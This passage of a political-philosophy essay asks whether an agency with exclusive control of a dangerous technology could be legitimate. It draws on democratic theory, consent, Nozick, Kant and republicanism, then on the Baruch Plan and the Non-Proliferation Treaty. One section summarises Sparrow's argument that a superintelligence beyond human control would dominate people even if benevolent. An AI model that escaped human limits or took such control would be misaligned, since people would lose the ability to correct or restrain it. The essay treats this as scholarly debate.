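The founders could easily hold a vote at home, but if 90% of their citizens supported the Agency, that would be 36% of humanity, and the 60% who live elsewhere would have had no vote. Christiano thinks outsiders have a duty to respect a democracy's decisions because these reflect its members' interests. But the founders have the same duty towards other democracies. If one of them voted to build a well-regulated laboratory, the founders would have as much reason to respect its decision as it has to respect theirs.

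Before the whole world can vote, someone has to decide how to count the votes. If each state has one vote, the twelve founders have about 6% of the votes despite having 40% of the people. If each person has one vote and people always side with their own bloc, the founders lose every time. Christiano calls a group in this position a persistent minority, and thinks its existence undercuts the majority's authority because the group has a vote but no real means of affecting policy. The small country where an untreated disease kills 40,000 people a year could also become a persistent minority. Christiano's remedies are strong rights to be consulted or partial autonomy. Here, partial autonomy would presumably mean letting the country run its own laboratory, which would end the Agency's exclusive control.

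Christiano has a further doubt about equal votes in a case like this, because he thinks they are especially suitable when people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. The clearest case is what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. In his view, modern states often come close to this because their citizens depend on the same courts, schools and public services, but the world as a whole so far does not. For now he would give foreigners their say through negotiations between governments, provided the governments really represent their people and nobody takes unfair advantage. An outsider negotiating with the only supplier of a medicine is in a poor position to insist on fairness, so the negotiations would have to take place before the founders acquired control.

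The vote also needs a list of options, and whoever writes the list may determine the result. Suppose the world's voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cures and trusts one careful operator most | One holder | Several licensed holders | No holder |
| Wants the technology at home, and would sooner see it banned than leave it to the Agency | Several licensed holders | No holder | One holder |
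| Fears the technology and wants as few holders as possible | No holder | One holder | Several licensed holders |

Two thirds of the voters prefer one holder to several, two thirds prefer several to none, and two thirds prefer none to one. If the first ballot is between several holders and none, several wins and then loses to one holder, so the Agency gets its monopoly. If the first ballot is instead between one holder and several, one holder wins and then loses to none, so everybody is banned, even though the voters' opinions are the same. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this difficulty in combining equal votes into a rational collective choice is general. A majority for exclusive control might therefore reflect the order of the ballots, and outsiders would have good reason to ask who chose that order.

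Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, also worry about who controls the agenda. They note that some AI companies invite the public to contribute to decisions, but object that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever asks for input decides which questions are open. They most want to open the question of whether to build AGI at all, which they think a few people at a few companies are now deciding for everyone. They argue that no board of directors can represent all the people whose lives AGI would transform. They cite human cloning to show that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to.

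If democratic publics did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want close democratic oversight and a strong public developer working alongside the private ones, so more than one party would control AGI. But they write mainly about choices within democracies. Even after the best possible debate, a country that voted for AGI would also be deciding for people in other countries who had no vote.

### Affected or subjected

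Democratic theorists have two main principles for deciding who should have a vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom the decision binds should, though some versions also require that it coerce them. The principles give the same result for the ban but different results for the rest of the Agency's work.

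| The Agency's decision | Who has a say if it belongs to the affected | Who has a say if it belongs to the subjected |
|---|---|---|
| To run the technology | Everyone whom an accident could harm or a cure could help | Nobody outside the Agency, because running it gives outsiders no orders |
| To forbid others to run it | Almost everyone, including patients who lose a possible treatment | Everyone whom the ban binds |
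| To enforce the ban | People who face searches, blocked shipments or the side effects of a raid | Everyone whom the inspectors may force to comply |

The all-subjected principle thus supports an objection specifically to exclusive control. The founders could meet that objection by lifting the ban, and outsiders would then have no claim to a vote on how the Agency ran its own installations. But if an accident at one of those installations could kill people in the next country, it seems odd to deny those people a say merely because nobody gave them an order. The all-affected principle handles this case better.

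Its weakness is that it seems to include too many people. The Agency's work affects a patient who needs a cure, a shareholder in a rival drug company and people who aren't yet born. They have very different amounts at stake, and the unborn can't vote. Weighting votes by stakes would require someone to measure the stakes, and the founders would be tempted to do it themselves. We also can't tell whom a decision affects until we know the options, so someone would have to set the agenda before we knew who was entitled to set it. For example, patients with a rare disease have an interest in the Agency's research budget only if research on their disease is a possibility.

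The all-subjected principle is narrower, but it also reaches beyond national borders. Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce the foreigners who want to enter, and that coercive power in a democracy needs some form of democratic justification. He concludes that foreigners should have a say in border policy. David Miller and others have disputed this. Someone who thinks Abizadeh goes too far could still accept the outsiders' complaint, because border guards stop foreigners at their own state's frontier, while the Agency's inspectors enter other countries and tell the people there what they may build.

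Both principles therefore give outsiders a claim to a vote on the ban, but neither implies that the vote should go in the Agency's favour.

### When there is no time to vote

The founders may object that a catastrophe could happen before an election can be held. Mittiga, who like Peter asks about undemocratic decisions in an emergency, raised this objection in a 2022 article on climate change and authoritarian power. Proceduralists should take it seriously, since people who die in a catastrophe lose their say. The philosopher Bernard Williams also put security first. He thought a state must provide security to be legitimate, but must also justify how it does so.

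Christiano gives a reason to doubt that undemocratic power is safer. By 2011, he thought, growing evidence showed that robust democracies protect basic rights significantly better than authoritarian states do. He also finds it hard to see how giving power to an even smaller minority would be a reliable remedy if a majority might abuse a minority. Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines suggests that they can also deal with some threats to life. But these findings are about states, and famines develop slowly enough for newspapers and voters to react, so the findings are weaker evidence about an accident that kills people within hours.

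For an accident like that, even strict proceduralists can make an exception. Viehoff accepts that the quality of a decision sometimes matters more than equal control over it, and thinks we should then regret having to give up that equality. So if a reactor is about to explode, the Agency may shut it down without asking anyone. But the exception rests on the results of acting quickly, so a proceduralist who makes it holds a mixed view for emergencies.

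The exception is much harder to extend to a permanent ban. Climate change and a dangerous technology both threaten people for generations, which leaves time for many votes. Peter and Mittiga also require that the democratic process is failing to act, and the founders would struggle to meet this condition if they had never asked outsiders to take part in such a process.

Before any accident, representatives of everyone under the ban could agree on a rule that lets the Agency close a failing installation at once, requires it to publish its reasons within a month, and keeps the installation closed after that only if an assembly agrees. The Agency could then act as fast as a dictator, but with the authority of a procedure in which outsiders had a say. Such a rule could instead give these emergency powers to a safety inspectorate that operated no installations, while several licensed bodies ran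 the technology.

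## Rights, consent and freedom from domination

Many proceduralists think that if a world assembly votes to close every outside laboratory, the countries that voted against closure must comply. A follower of John Locke would first ask whether those countries had agreed to let the assembly decide. Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody comes under another's political power without consent. In his view, a majority can bind a minority only because everyone has already agreed to accept majority decisions.

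### Consent, one person at a time

Simmons defends a demanding modern version of this view. He separates justification from legitimacy. Saving 3 million lives a year can help to justify the Agency, but it can't give the Agency a right to direct you. That right depends on your own free and informed consent.

He rejects hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if they were reasonable, because what people ought to choose is different from what they have chosen. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, similarly discusses why people's interest in creating a state does not justify its power over them.

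Actual consent would solve the particularity problem. If every person on Earth authorised the Agency and nobody authorised the Consortium, the Agency would have a right that the Consortium lacked, regardless of which scored higher in June. Technicians who took over the installations by changing the locks would still lack anyone's consent. But Simmons thinks people can't bind themselves to immoral arrangements, even by consenting to them. If the Agency's charter let it detain physicists without trial, signing the charter would not make the detentions legitimate.

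But the Agency needs everyone's consent, because a contract between two parties can't impose duties on a third. If 99% of humanity consented, the Agency would still have no authority over the other 1%, and just one of them with the right skills and a laboratory could end its exclusive control. Even if only governments had to agree, unanimity would be unlikely. If each of 200 states independently had a 98% chance of consenting, the chance that all of them did would be about 2%.

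On Simmons's view, refusers still have a moral duty to do their fair share for people in need, and they would have to join an institution if that were the only way to fulfil such a duty. Some acts are also so wrong that anyone may stop them. Simmons thinks that even the Nazi government, which had no right to rule, was justified in punishing rapists. An Agency that no one had consented to could likewise stop a refuser's dangerous reactor, but it could not stop a safe one.

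### Hume's objection

The Scottish philosopher David Hume objects in *Of the Original Contract* that governments almost never arise by consent. He writes that nearly all of them began with conquest, usurpation or both. Even after the English Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. Ancient Athens was the most extensive democracy Hume knew of, yet fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey its laws ever voted for them. He grants that consent is "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists. Since it rarely exists, he thinks some other foundation must be possible.

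Locke argued that people can tacitly consent to a government by living under it. The founders could similarly claim that outsiders who take the Agency's medicines have accepted its ban. Hume replies that people can consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language can't freely choose to leave his country. Saying that he consents by staying is like saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. A parent who gives a sick child the only available medicine is in much the same position, and the Agency itself has eliminated the alternatives.

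Hume's strongest example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its government and laws. A state would be in a similar position if it had other sources of medicine and read the Agency's charter before joining.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume's own solution was to justify political authority by its beneficial consequences. Adopting it would return the founders to instrumentalism. Simmons also thinks real consent is rare, but he concludes that no existing state is legitimate, although some do enough good to deserve support. If he is right, the founding governments can't give the Agency an authority they never had over their own citizens, and outsider governments can't refuse that authority on their citizens' behalf. A physicist in an outsider country could then reject both the Agency's orders and her own government's.

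Hume's history of governments founded without consent is less useful for defending a body that doesn't exist yet. It is too late to ask William the Conqueror's subjects for their consent, but the founders can ask outsiders before the Agency opens. If they don't ask because they expect a refusal, they can hardly blame the lack of consent on circumstances.

### Nozick's argument from risk

Robert Nozick tried to show that a monopoly could arise without violating anyone's rights, even if some people never agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that one agency would come to dominate because disputes are easier to settle between clients of the same agency than between clients of different ones, so customers would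 move to the largest. A few people would still prefer to protect themselves or use a smaller agency. Anarchists such as Murray Rothbard objected that the large agency could become a state only by suppressing these competitors, which would violate their rights.

Nozick's answer is about risk. Suppose an independent decides who robbed him by a method that often picks the wrong person, and then punishes whoever it picks. The dominant agency may stop him from using this method on its clients, provided that it compensates him for the disadvantage. Nozick was discussing ways of establishing guilt, but a similar argument is possible for a technology that can kill by accident:

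1. People may protect themselves against activities that pose a serious enough risk to them.
2. An outside laboratory that hasn't shown it is safe poses such a risk to the founders' citizens.
3. These citizens may stop the laboratory, and may hire the Agency to do it for them.
4. The laboratory might never have harmed anyone, so stopping it may deprive innocent people of something valuable.
5. Those who stop a risky activity for their own safety must compensate the people they stop for the disadvantage.
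6. The Agency pays this compensation.
7. Therefore, the Agency violates nobody's rights by stopping the laboratory.
8. Only the Agency is strong enough to stop unsafe laboratories everywhere, so it has a monopoly in practice.

This argument serves the founders better than arguments from total welfare, because it doesn't require sacrificing anyone for the general good. Nozick writes that there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives", so a gain to one person doesn't cancel a loss to another. The argument also avoids Simmons's problem, since the Agency needs its clients' consent but not the laboratory's.

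An outsider might offer the same deal in reverse and promise to run its laboratory and compensate anyone it harms. Nozick explains why this would be unacceptable. If you know that someone may borrow your car next month and will fully compensate you, you don't spend the month in fear. You would be afraid if someone might break your arm, even for a generous payment. People who were afraid but escaped injury would get nothing for their fear, and the person responsible might be unable to pay. Death is beyond compensation altogether. The Agency can pay for most of what a closed laboratory loses, but nobody can pay the victims of a catastrophe. (The Agency's own accidents would be just as impossible to compensate, and outsiders may fear them just as much.)

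Deciding how much risk is serious enough is harder. Nozick considers a rule under which an act violates your rights if the expected harm to you, its probability multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed level. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 80 million of the world's 8 billion people. Each person's chance of being killed is then 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly an American's chance of dying on the roads. Some people will think that one laboratory should not impose that much risk on everybody. But the rule counts only the expected harm to each person, so it makes no difference that 80 million people would die together. Nozick leaves open whether rights may be violated to avoid what he calls "catastrophic moral horror". If the founders relied on that exception, they would again be arguing from consequences.

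Steps 4 and 5 also need the risk to fall within a fairly narrow range. If the risk is low, step 1 doesn't allow anyone to interfere. If it is so high that running the laboratory would itself violate people's rights, they are entitled to stop it, and it is unclear why they should pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises this difficulty about unreliable ways of judging guilt. If people have a strict right not to undergo them, compensation seems unnecessary.

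### What outsiders would receive

Nozick illustrates compensation for a disadvantage with the case of a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. He argues that those who forbid it should pay the extra cost of taxis, but need not compensate the person for every lost pleasure of driving. He contrasts this with fuller kinds of compensation. *Full* compensation is just enough to leave the person glad, afterwards, that it all happened. *Market* compensation is what the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated beforehand.

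Suppose an outside laboratory would save its country $200 million a year on medicines and earn another $300 million from exports. The founders would pay up to $3 billion a year to have it closed.

| Measure | What it would cover | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | The extra cost of buying medicines from the Agency | $200 million |
| Full compensation | All the benefits the country loses | Just over $500 million |
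| Market compensation | A price both sides would accept | Between $500 million and $3 billion |

Nozick's principle seems to require only the first payment, because most countries don't earn export profits from the technology. The principle covers activities that people generally engage in, such as driving. The founders might claim that they owe nothing because running this technology isn't such an activity, but treating the sick is, and the ban makes treatment more expensive or impossible.

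The country with the disease that kills 40,000 people a year has a stronger claim. Nozick says that when a loss can't be compensated, a rule that permits an act only if compensation is paid in effect forbids it. If the ban prevents the country from saving those patients, no sum of money will make up for their deaths, so the Agency would have to supply the treatment itself. If it can't, this argument doesn't justify closing a laboratory that could, unless the laboratory is so dangerous that people may stop it without paying compensation.

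The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Nozick for being inconsistent about whether compensation can justify overriding a right. To answer the anarchist, he treats a right as something others may override if they pay enough. Later in the same book, he argues that the state may not take the fruits of your labour without your consent, and he does not suggest that paying you would make this acceptable. If rights have this stronger form, an outsider with a right to run its laboratory could refuse any offer the Agency made.

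### A rival that is just as safe

Nozick's reasoning treats the dominant agency's rivals differently, depending on what it knows about them. Applied to laboratories, it gives these results:

| Outside laboratory | May the Agency stop it? | Does the Agency have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless, or intended to cause harm | Yes | No |
| Perhaps safe, but unproven | Yes | Yes |
| Known to be about as safe as the Agency | No | There is nothing to pay for |

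The last row covers the Consortium. If the Agency claimed that its citizens had a right not to live with the Consortium's level of risk, it would have to admit that its own installations violated the same right. The argument therefore supports inspections much better than exclusive control. Inspections might be the only way for the Agency to learn that the Consortium is safe, but once it knows, it has to leave the Consortium alone.

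A harder case is a laboratory that is safe but can't yet prove it. Nozick would let the Agency stop it, but according to the encyclopedia's notes, he never considers how much compensation such a laboratory should get. It has posed no unusual danger to anyone, so the low payment for disadvantage seems unfair. The Agency could also prevent the laboratory from ever proving its safety by refusing to inspect it.

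Nozick's work can support stopping even a rival that has proven equally safe. He notes that acts can each be safe enough to allow but too dangerous in total. Suppose people may reasonably refuse to live with more than a 1.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each laboratory adds 1%. Either laboratory alone is then acceptable, but both together are not. This is probably the founders' best reason for stopping such a rival, but it equally supports stopping the Agency and letting the Consortium operate. Nozick thinks banning every act that contributes to such a total would be too strict, and he admits that without a government nobody is entitled to decide which acts to allow.

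The Agency would also judge its rivals' safety. Suppose 10 of 100 outside laboratories are dangerous, and the Agency's inspectors fail 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. They would close 27 laboratories, 18 of which were safe. If the Agency gained from having fewer competitors, it might not try hard to improve its tests. Having to pay for each closure would give it some reason to improve them, but the payments for disadvantage might be too small to matter.

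In Nozick's view, anyone may resist a method they honestly believe to be too dangerous. The dominant agency has no special privilege to act on its own judgement, but it is the only one strong enough to enforce its view. The Consortium's inspectors therefore have as much right to close the Agency's sites, though they lack the means to do so.

According to Simmons, Nozick also has a theory of what would make such an agency legitimate. Everyone shares a right to punish wrongdoing, and the agency authorised by the most people holds the largest share of that right. If the founders' citizens had all authorised the Agency, it would have the authorisation of 40% of humanity, more than any single outsider state. But if the other 60% authorised the Consortium, the Consortium would have the better claim. Either body could claim only a right to punish wrongdoers, which would not apply to a careful laboratory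 that does nothing wrong.

### Kant on one party's will

Immanuel Kant thought something was wrong with this situation even if both bodies are honest and careful. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that when someone claims a piece of land, everyone else comes under a new duty to stay off it. He argues that one person's will can't impose that duty by itself, because other people are equally free and would become subject to that person's choice. The claim is only provisional until there is a common authority.

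When the Agency adds a method to its prohibited list, twelve governments try to create a duty for the whole world. On Kant's view, they can't do this by themselves, even if they are right about the danger.

Common institutions would add a way to make rules in everyone's name, judges who aren't parties to the dispute, and enforcement that applies equally to all sides. For example, a tribunal with judges chosen by neither the Agency nor the laboratory could review each closure, and the tribunal's inspectors could also close the Agency's own sites. Such institutions might choose a single operator or license several, but the Agency would no longer decide its own case.

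A Kantian institution wouldn't necessarily give outsiders a vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant's test is whether everyone *could* have consented to a law. He also denied that people may rebel against an unjust ruler, although he defended their freedom to criticise one in print. Hypothetical consent and the freedom to criticise are weak protections against an Agency that ignores criticism.

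Kant's duty to enter a common legal order helps the founders, because people who can't avoid affecting one another may force each other to fulfil it. The founders could therefore press outsiders to join a world body that regulated the technology, but they would have to join it too and accept its rulings against the Agency. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), however, Kant rejected forcing states into a larger state, because they already have laws of their own, and proposed a voluntary federation. He might have thought differently about forcing states to join if a machine in one country could kill millions in the next.

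### The kindly master

Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers think a slave with a kind master isn't free at all, even if the master never beats him, feeds him well and lets him do as he likes, because he can act as he wishes only while his master stays in a good mood. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is almost as free as anyone else.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interfering party's decision, and nothing forces that party to respect other people's interests as those people see them.

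The law interferes with everybody, but Pettit doesn't think it dominates people who can effectively contest it. If the Agency closes a laboratory, it doesn't necessarily dominate the owners if they can appeal to a body that can reverse the decision. If they can only ask the Agency's director to reconsider, they are at the director's mercy, even if the director is wise and usually says yes. The Agency's medical results don't change this, because a kind and competent master still has power that the people under him can't effectively contest.

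Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A health minister from an outsider country would fail it if she left a criticism of the founders out of her speech because a shipment of medicine was due the next month, even if nobody had threatened her.

People who care only about actual interference will ask what she has lost if the danger exists only in her mind. A republican can answer that she has good reason to be careful, because the director could stop the shipment and she could do nothing about it. The republican objection differs from the earlier worry that a good holder may get worse, because it applies from the first day, even if the Agency never changes.

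Sparrow applies the definition to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in almost every field. He starts with a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky about a future in which computers had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who worry about this future look for ways to make such a system benevolent. Sparrow argues that we still wouldn't be free under a benevolent system, just as pets aren't free when their owners are kind.

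Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly system would interfere only in our interests, perhaps after asking us what we wanted. He thinks this isn't enough unless we could also stop the system when it failed to convince us. Citizens' ultimate check on a government is that they can overthrow it, but people who write about superintelligence generally assume a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

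A more ambitious reply is that the system's designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow answers that a system that could harm us if it wanted to would still dominate us, even if we were certain that it never would. To preserve our freedom, the designers would have to make it incapable of wanting to harm us. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a system with one would be a genuine agent. The limit might also be dangerous, because the system could not revise its idea of our interests if that idea were mistaken.

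Sparrow takes no position on whether a superintelligence is likely, but he concludes that if there is a real risk of one, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He also concedes that in some circumstances we might have to agree to become an AI's pets, so he treats the loss of freedom as a very serious harm that something else could conceivably outweigh. The founders could likewise argue that something outweighs the loss of freedom under the Agency. But a council of human beings is much easier to restrain than Sparrow's superintelligence, so the founders have less excuse for imposing that loss on outsiders.

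### Fifty masters

The founders can also use Pettit's definition against their critics. If the Agency gave up its ban and fifty private laboratories started using the technology, each of them could kill you without having to consult you. You would have fifty masters instead of one, and some of them might be unkind.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that breaking up a monopoly is enough to make people free. Pettit wants the state to protect people from private masters, as long as it doesn't become another. Laboratories that could restrain one another might help, but you would probably have to ask one of them to protect you from the rest, and it could set conditions. If a laboratory could do its damage before the others noticed, they couldn't protect you.

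The reply is less convincing about laboratories that could kill people only by accident. A laboratory's owners don't choose an accidental leak, so they can't use it to make you obey. But they do decide to expose you to the risk, and if you can't contest that decision, a republican can object to it too.

Fifty unaccountable laboratories may therefore be worse than one unaccountable Agency. But the Agency would reduce domination only if it answered to outsiders and some institution were strong enough to overrule it. An institution that could control the world's only holder of the technology could probably control several smaller licensed laboratories too. The founders might reply that fifty laboratories are harder to watch than one. That is plausible, but they would have to show that two or three are also harder to watch than one.

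## Atomic energy, smallpox and advanced AI as test cases

In 1946 the United States faced a real version of the founders' choice. It had the only atomic bombs, but the online history *The Manhattan Project* recounts that two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted the lead would last no more than three or four years. American officials decided to propose an international body that would take over dangerous atomic work from every country, including their own.

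### The Atomic Development Authority

Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The report, finished in March 1946, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority would mine and refine uranium and thorium, run the plants that make material for bombs, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do all other research, produce radioactive isotopes and eventually run certain power reactors, with licences and fuel from the Authority.

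The Authority would therefore have had exclusive control over part of the technology. The ban would also have covered the United States, which would have handed over its plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The excluded countries would still have had some influence, because the Authority would have recruited staff from many nations and answered to a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, much as American agencies answer to committees of Congress. A small country without a seat on the Council would have been more like the Agency's outsiders.

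The consultants defended the monopoly mainly as a way to detect cheating. Under it, they wrote, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for, as they would if countries were allowed to mine for peaceful purposes.

Suppose inspectors visit 100 licensed national plants, two of which secretly divert material. They raise the alarm at 80% of the plants that divert material and 5% of those that don't. On average, they will raise 1.6 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones. Because about three in four alarms are false, other governments will hesitate to act on them. If no country may run such a plant at all, inspectors who find one need little further evidence of a violation.

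This is a better argument than most available to the founders, because it gives even a careful outsider a reason to stay out. The outsider's plant may be safe, but permitting plants like it makes dangerous ones harder to recognise. An indirect instrumentalist could accept the argument without accusing the outsider of anything.

The argument covers only activities that could lead to a bomb, and the consultants wanted the Authority to take over no more than security required. To separate dangerous activities from safe ones, they relied on "denaturing" uranium and plutonium to make them unusable in weapons. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this isn't technically possible. If the consultants had known this, they would probably have had to extend the monopoly to power reactors or rely more on the inspections they distrusted.

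They expected the boundary to move as science advanced, but left open whether national governments, a UN body or the Authority itself would redraw it. This was an important question because whoever can move the boundary can impose new duties on every country.

The consultants also saw that their argument didn't favour control by one country. While all the plants were in the United States, other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret projects. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among several countries. The Authority could not have defended a plant against the country around it, and a UN guard would have been little more than a token. But if a country seized the plant on its soil, other countries would still have similar plants on theirs. The consultants thought that country would need at least a year to make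 enough bombs to affect a war.

This design partly solves the problem of replacing a holder that fails. If the Agency turned bad in year eleven, nobody else could run the technology, whereas several countries could have taken over the Authority's work. Those same countries could also have started making bombs, so making the Authority replaceable meant giving up some security. Countries without a plant would have gained much less, and the consultants promised an end to insecurity only to "the major powers".

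### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oppenheimer's group had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) made punishment central. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

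| | Oppenheimer's group | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce | They stay in national hands |
| Mining | The Authority does all of it | Private industry does much of it under the Authority's control | It stays in national hands |
| American bombs | The United States transfers them in stages | The United States disposes of them once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
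| Violations | They warn other countries to prepare their defences | They bring fixed penalties that no country can veto | National laws set the penalties, and the Security Council veto remains |

Baruch wanted penalties for possessing a bomb or the material for one, for seizing the Authority's property, for interfering with its work and for running a dangerous project without a licence. He was thus defending the claim to enforce the ban, which the consultants had said little about. His reason was that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a response.

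Baruch said there should be no veto for those who "violate their solemn agreements". Enforcement therefore depended on consent, and he offered no argument for punishing a country that had never signed. But if the Soviet Union had refused to sign and kept its own mines, the Authority would not have had a monopoly.

Gromyko's main objections, made in a speech on 14 February 1947, were that the American proposals would secure a monopoly for one country, delay a ban on the bomb, and violate the UN Charter by removing the veto (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947).

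The accusation of monopoly was wrong about the plan's final stage, when the United States would have had no bombs or dangerous plants. It was fairer about the earlier years, because the United States would have kept making bombs until the controls worked. Baruch also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet raw materials, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the Americans conceded very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have abandoned the process partway through without giving up much.

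Any holder that promises to share power later creates the same difficulty. Even if everyone could accept the final arrangement, they would first have to live under one that only the holder had chosen, and trust the holder to keep its promise.

Gromyko's plan put most of the risk on the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs within three months and then relied on other governments to punish violators within their own countries. The Soviet position moved a little in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

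Proceduralists could take either side on the veto. Abolishing it for atomic matters would have exposed the United States to the same penalties as everyone else, while keeping it would have let five countries protect themselves from punishment. But without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose almost every important vote, which would have made it what Christiano calls a persistent minority. When the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946, ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

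The Soviet Union had also joined the UN under a charter that required its agreement before the Security Council could impose sanctions. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. If so, Baruch had little to gain from abolishing the veto, and his insistence on doing so gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse his plan.

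The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the US Department of Energy's history *International Control* describes it as no longer viable by early 1947. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes could have produced the failure. The two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 were negotiating largely for propaganda. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The failure is therefore weak evidence that an international holder can't work. But it counts against any theory that treats outsiders' consent as a formality, because the Authority most needed the agreement of the country best able to build bombs on its own.

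### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits the spread of nuclear weapons without giving any one state exclusive control of them. It recognises five nuclear weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and Article VI requires every member, including the five, to pursue negotiations towards disarmament.

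The American political scientist Joseph Nye defended this unequal bargain in a 1985 article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*. His defence was broadly consequentialist. If the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely, even countries without them can be better off under a treaty that treats them unequally.

Twenty years later, Nye (2005) still saw a strong moral case for stopping further proliferation because it endangers everyone, and he rejected the idea that sovereignty let Iran or North Korea do whatever they wished. He added that the treaty also binds the nuclear states, and that they should reduce the role of their weapons and avoid new programmes that suggest they might use them. But he thought Article VI required prompt disarmament only if it would increase stability, and he didn't believe it would while undemocratic states were cheating on their legal obligations.

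History gives this defence some support. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be as many as twenty nuclear states within a decade. There are nine today, only one more than in the mid-1980s. Pakistan and North Korea have built weapons since then, and South Africa has given them up. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from seeking weapons.

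Even if the treaty deserves most of the credit, Nye's argument supports having few nuclear states, but not these five in particular. The treaty recognises countries as nuclear-weapon states if they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Like the founders' claim to have mastered the technology first, this rule is based on priority, regardless of how safely a country keeps its weapons. A well-run nuclear state that tested its first bomb in 1968 would have to disarm to join.

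Under the exception for stability, disarmament is due only when it would make the world more stable, and in practice the nuclear states decide for themselves when that is. They are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, which deals with serious violations by other states. Another state can therefore face sanctions for breaking its side of the bargain, but each of the five can veto any sanctions against itself.

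Critics have long called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. The Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots Unfairness in Nuclear Weapons Possession* suggests that the treaty may be unique in history, because it creates a general norm against the spread of a weapon while in effect legitimising some countries' possession of it. Some critics conclude that everyone should disarm, and others that more countries should be allowed to have nuclear weapons. Either change would reduce the inequality, but on Nye's reasoning, spreading the weapons would make the world more dangerous. In 2017, 122 states that had no nuclear weapons endorsed a treaty that prohibits such weapons for all.

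People also disagree about whether the treaty's unfairness affects its results. Many arms control supporters think the unfairness weakens the treaty's legitimacy and will eventually make countries abandon it. Conservative critics reply that India, Iran and North Korea acted on their own security interests and would have done so however the United States behaved. If the critics are right, a consequentialist has less reason to worry about the unfairness, and anyone who objects to it has to say that unequal treatment is wrong in itself.

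The treaty is easier to reconcile with rights-based views than the Agency is. Governments chose to join it, and they may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A follower of Simmons would still ask whether citizens had authorised their governments to sign, and some governments probably joined under pressure from a powerful ally. The ban also supports only a limited claim to exclude others, because it rests on promises. A country that promised not to build a bomb does wrong by building one, but the treaty gives the five nuclear states no right to bomb a reactor in a country that never made the promise.

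### Smallpox

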